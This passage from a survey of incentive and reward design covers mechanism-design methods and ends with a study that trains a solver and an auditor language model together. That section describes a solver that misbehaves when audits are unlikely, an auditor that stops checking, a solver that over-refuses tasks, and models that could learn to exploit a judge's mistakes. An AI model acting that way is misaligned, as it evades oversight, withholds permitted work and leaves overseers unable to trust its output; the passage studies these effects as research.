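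Letchford gives an approximate method for the case with full memory and signals. It adapts an algorithm for finding correlated equilibria in stochastic games by dropping the designer's incentive constraints, as Conitzer and Korzhyk did for games played once.

### Learning the motive from behavior

Zhang and Parkes proposed a way to learn an agent's rewards by watching how it responds to incentives. The designer keeps a set of possible reward functions. In each round, the designer guesses one, computes incentives that would make the agent strictly prefer the target policy if the guess were right, and offers them. If the agent follows the target policy, the process ends. Otherwise, the agent's behavior must still be optimal for its true rewards plus the incentives, and this gives new linear inequalities that the true rewards satisfy and the guess does not. The designer deletes every reward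 function that violates them and guesses again.

Suppose the only unknown were the smallest reward that would get the agent to make one move, somewhere between 0 and 10. If the designer always guessed the middle of the remaining range, each refusal would halve that range. With more unknowns, Zhang, Parkes and Chen have the designer guess near the center of the set of values not yet ruled out. Each failure then removes at least a fixed fraction of the set's volume, so the number of failures grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the initial volume and the smallest volume that matters. Their polynomial-time version estimates the center from random samples and achieves this with high probability.

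The method also works for a designer with no particular policy in mind, but it then has to solve an NP-hard problem in each round to choose the next incentives. In Zhang and Parkes's experiments, the method usually found the best incentives within a few rounds.

Letchford and colleagues do something similar for commitment games in which the designer does not know the agent's payoffs. The designer's mixed strategies divide into regions, one for each response by the agent, with flat boundaries between them. By trying strategies and watching the responses, the designer can locate the boundaries by binary search. In the two-by-two game with type 1, ten trials are enough to locate the boundary at $p = 0.5$ to within a thousandth. In general, with $d$ actions for the designer and $k$ for the agent, the number of trials is proportional to

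$$\frac{k\log k}{\varepsilon} + d\,k^2 L,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of all strategies in the smallest region that matters and $L$ is the number of digits of precision. The first term is the cost of finding at least one strategy in every region by random sampling.

Learning is even easier if the agent has one of $\tau$ known types and never changes. The designer tries the best commitment for each type for one round and keeps the one with the highest payoff. One of these is the best commitment for the true type, so none of the others can do better. If a new agent of random type arrives each round, the designer can learn all it needs about the probabilities of the types by testing at most $2\tau$ commitments, each for long enough to see how often the agents take each action. It must still find the best commitment for that mix of types, which is NP-hard. Letchford and colleagues doubt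 that real security forces could accept the losses during such a learning phase, and think it more practical in electronic commerce.

### Agents that imitate another type

These learning methods assume the agent responds honestly. Letchford and colleagues assume either that a new agent arrives in every round or that the agent ignores the future. An agent that expects to meet the designer again may imitate a different type until the designer has settled on a commitment.

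In the two-by-two game, a designer that had learned the agent's type would play $p = 0.5$ against type 1 and $p = 1$ against type 2, for an average of 3.75. But type 1 gets only 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ and would get 1 by playing L when $p = 1$, so it does better by responding as type 2 would while the designer is learning. The designer then always plays U, getting 2 from type 1 and 4 from type 2. Its average is 3, the same as if it had learned nothing.

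To prevent this, the designer can announce in advance which commitment it will make after each kind of behavior, and choose the commitments so that no type gains by imitating another. This is the same problem as designing a menu. Playing $p = 0.2$ against an agent that behaves like type 1 and $p = 0.8$ against one that behaves like type 2 removes the incentive to imitate and gives the designer 3.5. No other plan does better in this game, even with lotteries.

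The hardness result of Gan, Han and colleagues therefore applies when there are many types and the designer wants the best protection against imitation using one definite commitment for each type. If every agent behaved honestly, the designer could plan for each type separately with the linear programs for a single agent. When agents imitate other types, guaranteeing a fraction $1/|\Theta|^{1-\epsilon}$ of the optimum is NP-hard. Lotteries over commitments make this problem tractable too, and Gan, Han and colleagues note that work from 2019 had already used them to compute the best defense against imitation.

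## How such problems are solved in practice

Many design problems are NP-hard. Designers usually write the problem as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a general-purpose solver. For larger problems, they improve a scheme in small steps, or train real agents under different rewards and compare the results.

### Writing the agent's choice with binary variables

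The exact method replaces the agent's optimization with conditions that hold only when its choice is optimal. Take the four actions again, worth $u_a$ = 10, 9, 6 and 5 to the agent and $F_a$ = −20, −15, 4 and 8 to the designer, with penalties $t_a$ that cost 0.5 per unit. Let $X_a$ be 1 for the action the agent takes and 0 for the others, and let $v$ be the agent's best value. The designer solves

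$$\max_{t \ge 0,\,v,\,X}\; \sum_a F_aX_a - \tfrac12\sum_a t_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_a - t_a \;\le\; v \;\le\; u_a - t_a + M(1-X_a), \qquad \sum_a X_a = 1.$$

For the action with $X_a = 1$, the two inequalities force $v$ to equal that action's value, so no other action can be worth more. For the other actions, the constant $M$ makes the upper limit on $v$ too loose to have any effect.

A solver first lets the $X_a$ take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. With $M = 5$, the best fractional answer penalizes actions 1 and 2 by 2 and 1, and sets $X_3 = 0.6$ and $X_4 = 0.4$. Its value of 4.1 is an upper limit on what any real scheme can achieve. The solver then splits the problem in two. Setting $X_4 = 1$ gives a total of 3, and setting $X_4 = 0$ gives at most 0.5. After solving three linear programs, it has found the best scheme and proved it optimal.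 This procedure, called branch and bound, can take exponentially many steps, but it often discards large groups of choices at once. If it runs out of time, it reports the best scheme so far and an upper limit on the optimum.

Zhang and Parkes wrote the first program of this kind for their problem of spending a limited budget of bonuses in an MDP. It has a binary variable $X_{sa}$ for each state and action, and the agent's values satisfy

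$$Q(s,a) \;\le\; V(s) \;\le\; Q(s,a) + M_v(1-X_{sa}), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s) + \Delta(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

The designer's expected total depends on the same policy. Writing it directly would give a sum of products $X_{sa}\,Q_G(s,a)$ of two unknowns, which a linear program cannot contain. Zhang and Parkes therefore use the same technique again, requiring $V_G(s)$ to lie within $M_G(1-X_{sa})$ of $Q_G(s,a)$. A third set of values tracks the expected bonus payments, which must stay within the budget. The designer can again guard against ties by requiring the chosen action's value to exceed the others' by a small margin.

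In 2008, a commercial solver on a desktop computer with 2 GB of memory took about 20 seconds to solve problems with 16 states, and 4 to 7 minutes to solve problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Solving one linear program for each policy would have taken thousands of years. But each additional state roughly doubled the solver's time. At that rate, 40 states would have taken the same machine about ten years.

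The solving time also depended on the kind of problem. Zhang and Parkes generated some instances with a random reward in every state and others based on the child who walks home from school. The solver tended to finish sooner when a state that was valuable to the designer lay near the start, as it often did in the random instances. The instances in a hardness proof have no such shortcut. These averages come from ten small instances of each size, all with $\gamma = 0.7$, so they are weak evidence about large problems or patient agents.

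### Why the large constants matter

The constant $M$ must be large enough to leave the true optimum available, but a larger constant makes the solver's upper limit less informative. For the four actions, whose true optimum is 3, the first linear program gives these limits:

| Constant $M$ | Upper limit on the designer's total |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.98 |

With $M = 1{,}000$, the fractional answer has no penalties and $X_4 = 0.995$. The missing 0.005 loosens the limit on $v$ by 5, the full amount the agent would lose by taking action 4 instead of action 1. The upper bound of 7.98 is therefore almost the 8 that the designer would get if it could command action 4. The solver needs five linear programs instead of three, because the case $X_4 = 0$ appears to allow a total of 3.92 and has to be split again. In a problem with 100 binary variables, such weak bounds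 can force the solver to examine many more cases.

A very large constant can even produce a wrong answer. Solvers use rounded arithmetic and typically treat a number within about 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. With $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, a solver would accept $X_4 = 0.999995$, which again loosens the limit by 5. It may then report that the designer can get almost 8 without any penalties, but the real agent would take action 1 and the designer would lose 20.

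A constant that is too small removes good schemes without warning. Suppose action 4 were worth only 5 to the designer. The best scheme would then induce action 3 for a total of 0.5. Under that scheme, action 4 would be worth 1 less to the agent than action 3. With $M = 0.5$, the program excludes the scheme because this gap exceeds $M$. The solver instead returns a scheme that induces action 4, for a total of 0, as optimal.

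In an MDP, the rewards give a safe value. Zhang and Parkes use

$$M_v = \frac{\Delta_{\max} + \max_s R(s) - \min_s R(s)}{1-\gamma},$$

the widest possible difference between two of the agent's values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and bonuses go up to 1, this is about 6.7 for $\gamma = 0.7$ but 200 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so a patient agent makes the program weaker. Uncertainty about the agent's rewards has the same effect. When they are unknown, the constant has to cover every reward function the agent might have, and Zhang and Parkes expected tighter bounds on those rewards to speed up their program.

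A general bilevel linear program has no such formula. For each of the agent's constraints, the solver has to choose whether the constraint holds with equality or its multiplier is zero, and it needs a constant that bounds the multipliers. Suppose the agent maximizes $y$ subject to $0.001y \le x$. Its best response is $y = 1{,}000x$, and the constraint's multiplier is 1,000. If the designer guessed that 100 was a safe bound, the solver would wrongly report that the problem has no solution.

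The formulation in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* also uses multipliers. Its variables count how often, with discounting, the agent takes each action in each state, and either the count is zero or the action is optimal. But in an MDP, both the count and the amount by which an action falls short of the best one have natural bounds. For $\gamma = 0.9$ the counts add up to 10, so none can exceed 10, and the range of the rewards limits the shortfall.

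### Moving the answer away from a tie

These programs usually assume that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favor, so the solver tends to return a scheme that leaves the agent indifferent. In an example from *Robust Reward Design*, an agent can walk to a goal worth 3 or one worth 2. The designer can place a reward on the way to the second goal and gets 1 if the agent passes that point. With a budget of 1, the designer can at best make the two goals equally attractive to the agent. If the agent then chooses the first goal, the designer gets nothing, and no other scheme within the budget does better.

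If the designer has a budget of 1.5 and places all of it, the agent is strictly better off on the second path. The designer still gets 1 if the agent perceives the reward as anything above 1. In general, when the designer's payoff counts visits to the states where it can place rewards, there is a scheme that achieves the optimum however the agent breaks ties if and only if the designer can reach the optimum without using its whole budget.

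A second mixed-integer program finds such a scheme. It fixes the designer's payoff at the optimum from the first program and maximizes the margin $c$ by which any one placed reward could rise or fall without changing the agent's best response. Checking the rewards one at a time is enough because the schemes that induce a given policy form a convex set. If that set contains all of these single shifts, it also contains every combination of shifts whose sizes add up to at most $c$.

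### Many agent types

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, applied mixed-integer programming to a designer who commits to a mixed strategy against an agent of unknown type. Their solver, DOBSS, uses one binary variable for each type and action. If $q_{\theta b}$ is 1 when type $\theta$ responds with $b$, and $v_\theta$ is that type's best value, the constraints are

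$$0 \;\le\; v_\theta - \sum_a p_a f_\theta(a,b) \;\le\; M(1-q_{\theta b}), \qquad \sum_b q_{\theta b} = 1.$$

The designer's payoff contains products $p_a q_{\theta b}$, and DOBSS replaces each with a new variable. For 20 types with four actions each, the resulting program has 80 binary variables, whereas solving one linear program per combination of responses would require about a trillion programs. In the worst case, the solver may still have to search a large share of those combinations.

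DOBSS became the core of ARMOR, the program used to randomize checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport. Larger tasks, such as scheduling air marshals across all the flights they cover, needed faster methods. A later solver, HBGS, ran orders of magnitude faster by splitting the problem into smaller ones, each with only some of the types, and using their solutions to prune the search.

Sometimes a designer can avoid the hard problem by adding another instrument. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, lets the designer send each type of agent a separate signal about the action the designer has drawn. In the paper's example, a firm can assign its one research team to either of two products and wants to keep a start-up out of the market. The start-up will make product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 otherwise. A start-up making product 1 stays out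 if the team works on that product at least two thirds of the time, and one making product 2 stays out if the team works on that product at least half the time. Without signals, the firm cannot satisfy both conditions, so it deters only the product 1 start-up and succeeds 55% of the time.

Now suppose the firm learns which kind of start-up it faces after it has assigned the team. It can choose between the products by a coin toss, which is enough to keep the second kind out without any message. It tells the first kind to stay out whenever the team is on product 1, and half the time when the team is on product 2. On hearing this message, the start-up infers a two-thirds chance that the team is on product 1, and stays out. The first kind gets the message three quarters of the time, so the firm succeeds with probability $0.55 \times 0.75 + 0.45$, or about 86%. Xu and colleagues compute the best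 plan of this kind with one linear program of polynomial size. But the problem is NP-hard again in security games, and the method helps only if the designer can send different signals to different types.

### Smoothing the agent's choice

For problems too large for a mixed-integer solver, researchers often turn to gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the scheme in the direction that most increases the designer's total. An exact optimizer gives these methods no slope to follow, but an agent with some randomness in its choices does. A softmax agent picks action $a$ with probability

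$$p_a = \frac{e^{w_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{w_b/\tau}},$$

where $w_a$ is the action's value to the agent after penalties and the temperature $\tau$ controls how random its choices are. As Hebbar and Langbort (2024) note in *Responding to Promises*, this response is always unique and changes continuously with the designer's commitment. Their bound on how fast it can change is proportional to $1/\tau$, so the response becomes steeper as the agent becomes more exact.

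With $\tau = 1$ and no penalties, a softmax agent facing the four actions takes action 1 about 72% of the time. A small penalty on that action raises the designer's average payoff by 1.27 per unit, more than the 0.5 per unit deducted for imposing it. The designer therefore has a reason to start adding penalties, which it lacked against the exact agent. With $\tau = 0.1$, the agent takes action 1 more than 99.99% of the time and the gain drops to about 0.002 per unit, so a designer following the slope posts no penalty.

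Even with $\tau = 1$, following the slope leads to a poor scheme. Small steps from zero end with penalties of about 7.5 on action 1 and 6.3 on action 2, because the designer keeps raising them to suppress the last few percent of bad choices. Under this scheme, the exact agent would take action 3 and the designer would lose about 2.9, whereas the best scheme earns 3. Lowering the temperature makes the modelled agent behave more like the exact one, but leaves the slopes nearly useless.

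A designer can also go the other way, by planning for an exact agent and then facing a softmax one. *Robust Reward Design* shows that if its scheme has a positive margin, the designer loses at most a fraction

$$\frac{2\tau\ln|A|}{b(1-\gamma)}$$

of its payoff, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $b$ is the gap between the agent's best total and the next best total it could get from a deterministic policy. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $b = 1$, the loss is at most 2.8% for $\tau = 0.001$ and 28% for $\tau = 0.01$.

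### Differentiating through the response

When the agent's response $y^*(x)$ varies smoothly with the scheme $x$, the designer can calculate the slope of its own total without solving the agent's problem again for every possible change. At the agent's optimum, the slope of its payoff $f$ is zero. Differentiating that condition shows how the optimum moves as the scheme changes, and the chain rule then gives

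$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y}\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial y^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of the scheme on the designer, and the second is the effect through the agent's response.

Suppose an agent chooses an effort $y$ that costs it $y^2/2$ and produces output worth $y$, of which it keeps a share $x$. Its best response is $y = x$, and the designer keeps $(1-x)y$. Raising the share costs the designer $y$ directly but also raises effort at a rate of 1, so the designer's payoff changes at a rate of $-x + (1-x) = 1 - 2x$. The payoff is highest when the share is one half.

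With many variables, computing the inverse in the formula takes a lot of work. In *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025) instead solve a linear system step by step, so the work per step grows only in proportion to the number of variables. They approximate the agent's response with a separate, short gradient search. In standard contract models, their method converges from random starting points to the optima economists had already derived. These models are an easy test, because in the basic one the designer's total has a single peak. The method also requires the agent's payoff to curve downward in every direction around its optimum. An agent that picks the best item from a list fails this condition, and its response has zero slope wherever the slope exists.

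### Stopping at a stationary point

A gradient method stops at a stationary point, where the slope no longer indicates any improvement. The best scheme is usually such a point, but so are many other schemes. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example with two agents, each with its own goal. The designer gets 5 if one agent goes to the other's goal instead, and 6 if both do. Redirecting the first agent takes a payment of 1, and redirecting the second takes a payment of 2.

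| Payments | Designer's payoff after payments |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |

All four schemes are stationary points. From any of them, paying slightly more doesn't change behavior, while paying slightly less saves almost nothing and may lose an agent. A designer that starts by paying nothing stays there, although paying only the first agent would earn it 4.

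The method in that work, from 2026, adjusts the payments and a model of the agents' policies together. It adds pressure on the policies until each agent does as well as it could under the current payments. The slope of an agent's total with respect to a bonus is simply how often the agent takes the rewarded action, with discounting, which makes the calculation cheap. The convergence theorem bounds the distance from stationarity after $K$ steps of size $\xi$ by a constant times

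$$\sqrt{\xi} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\xi K}}.$$

With the best step size, the bound shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The theorem does not cover how good the stationary point is.

The experiments show how much the algorithm's starting policies can matter. Two robots in a six-by-six grid preferred a goal worth 10, but the designer wanted each to go to a goal worth 8. All runs began with payments of 2 and differed only in these policies.

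| Starting policies | Final payments | Designer's final objective |
|---|---|---|
| The robots' best responses | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| The policies best for the designer | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to reach a goal the designer wants, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

The designer could not have earned more than 10 before payments, so the second run came close to the limit. Starting from what the robots would actually do led to almost nothing, though it seems the natural choice. A designer can run the method from many starting points and keep the best result, but unlike branch and bound, this gives no upper limit on how much better another solution could be.

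The problem also remains hard when the designer can learn over many rounds. Hebbar and Langbort study a designer that meets a series of softmax agents of unknown types and learns each agent's type afterwards. After $T$ rounds, the designer's total payoff falls short of the best fixed commitment's total by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero as $T$ grows. In every round, however, the designer has to find a nearly optimal commitment for the agents it has met so far. The objective is smooth but has many local maxima, and Hebbar and Langbort acknowledge that their method requires a lot of computation.

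### Tuning rewards for two language models

When the agent is a neural network, the designer may have no usable formula for how it responds to rewards. The designer can still train the agent under one set of rewards, measure the outcome, and try another. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, do this with two language models, a solver and an auditor. The solver writes a program for a coding task or declines to answer, and the auditor either writes a test meant to expose a bug or lets the program pass.

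The two agents' incentives depend on each other. In a simplified model, the solver gains $\Omega$ by misbehaving and loses $r_A - r_M$ if an audit catches it. The auditor gains $r_{\text{catch}}$ for a catch, loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm, and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit. The only equilibrium has probabilities

$$p_{\text{align}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

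of good behavior and of an audit. Suppose $\Omega = 0.5$, the solver's penalty is 1, a catch and a false alarm are worth 1 and −1, and an audit costs 0.2. The solver then behaves well 40% of the time and the auditor checks half of its answers. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the auditing and leaves the solver's behavior unchanged. Learning agents do not necessarily settle at this equilibrium, which is one reason Agarwal and colleagues vary the rewards during training.

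The designer in the experiment valued a correct program that passes at 1, a caught bug at 0.5, a refusal to answer at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and a missed bug at −1. The training rewards were a separate list of 12 numbers. Agarwal and colleagues wrote eight such lists by hand, including one that encourages auditing and one that encourages refusals. In each of 80 rounds, a controller picked a list, trained both models under it and measured the designer's value on held-out tasks. It favored lists that had recently done well while still trying the others. Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model.

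The three comparisons used the same number of training steps. One trained only the solver, with a reward of 1 for correct programs. The other two trained both models under fixed rewards, one with only zeros and ones and one with the default list from which the other seven lists derive. The table gives the share of all validation samples in which the solver submitted an incorrect program.

| Training method | Incorrect programs at the end |
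|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed zeros and ones | 60.8% |
| Solver only | 62.2% |

Before training, the share was 61.9%. The solver trained under changing rewards refused many tasks, but mostly ones it would have failed. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer, it failed 86% of the tasks it would otherwise have refused, compared with 58% of all tasks. With a reward of 0.1 for refusing, a solver trained alone refused almost everything.

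The fixed default rewards failed in the way the simplified model suggests. As the solver improved, auditing became less worthwhile, and in a check midway through training, the auditor let 99.7% of programs pass. The designer's value stayed negative throughout.

On 400 tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver trained under changing rewards submitted incorrect programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained under fixed rewards of zero and one. Yet it scored lower on the designer's measure than the untrained model because it refused too often. The changing rewards had taught it to refuse at a rate that suited the first set of tasks but was too high for LiveCodeBench.

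The evidence that the controller found good rewards is weaker. By the end, its estimates of the designer's value under the eight lists ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and it had used each list 8 to 11 times, when an even rotation would have used each 10 times. The default list ranked third, although training under it alone had gone badly. The estimates therefore seem to reflect how good the two models had become more than how good each list was. Switching lists may have helped regardless of which list came next. A controller that picked lists at random would have tested this, but none of the main comparisons does.

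The search was also small. The main run reserved about 60 hours of H100 processor time for 80 trials, or 45 minutes per trial. With just three possible values for each of the 12 rewards, there would be 531,441 lists, and trying each once would take about 400,000 processor-hours. Even that would not show which list is best, because a list's effect depends on what the models have already learned. In a further test, 40 longer trials gave a better result than 80, and 160 shorter ones gave a worse result, which suggests that the models need time to respond before the designer can judge a change.

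Agarwal and colleagues ran each main variant once, so part of the gap could be due to chance differences between training runs. Coding tasks also come with tests that show whether a program works. Without such tests, the designer would have to estimate its own payoff from a judge's verdicts, and both models could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.
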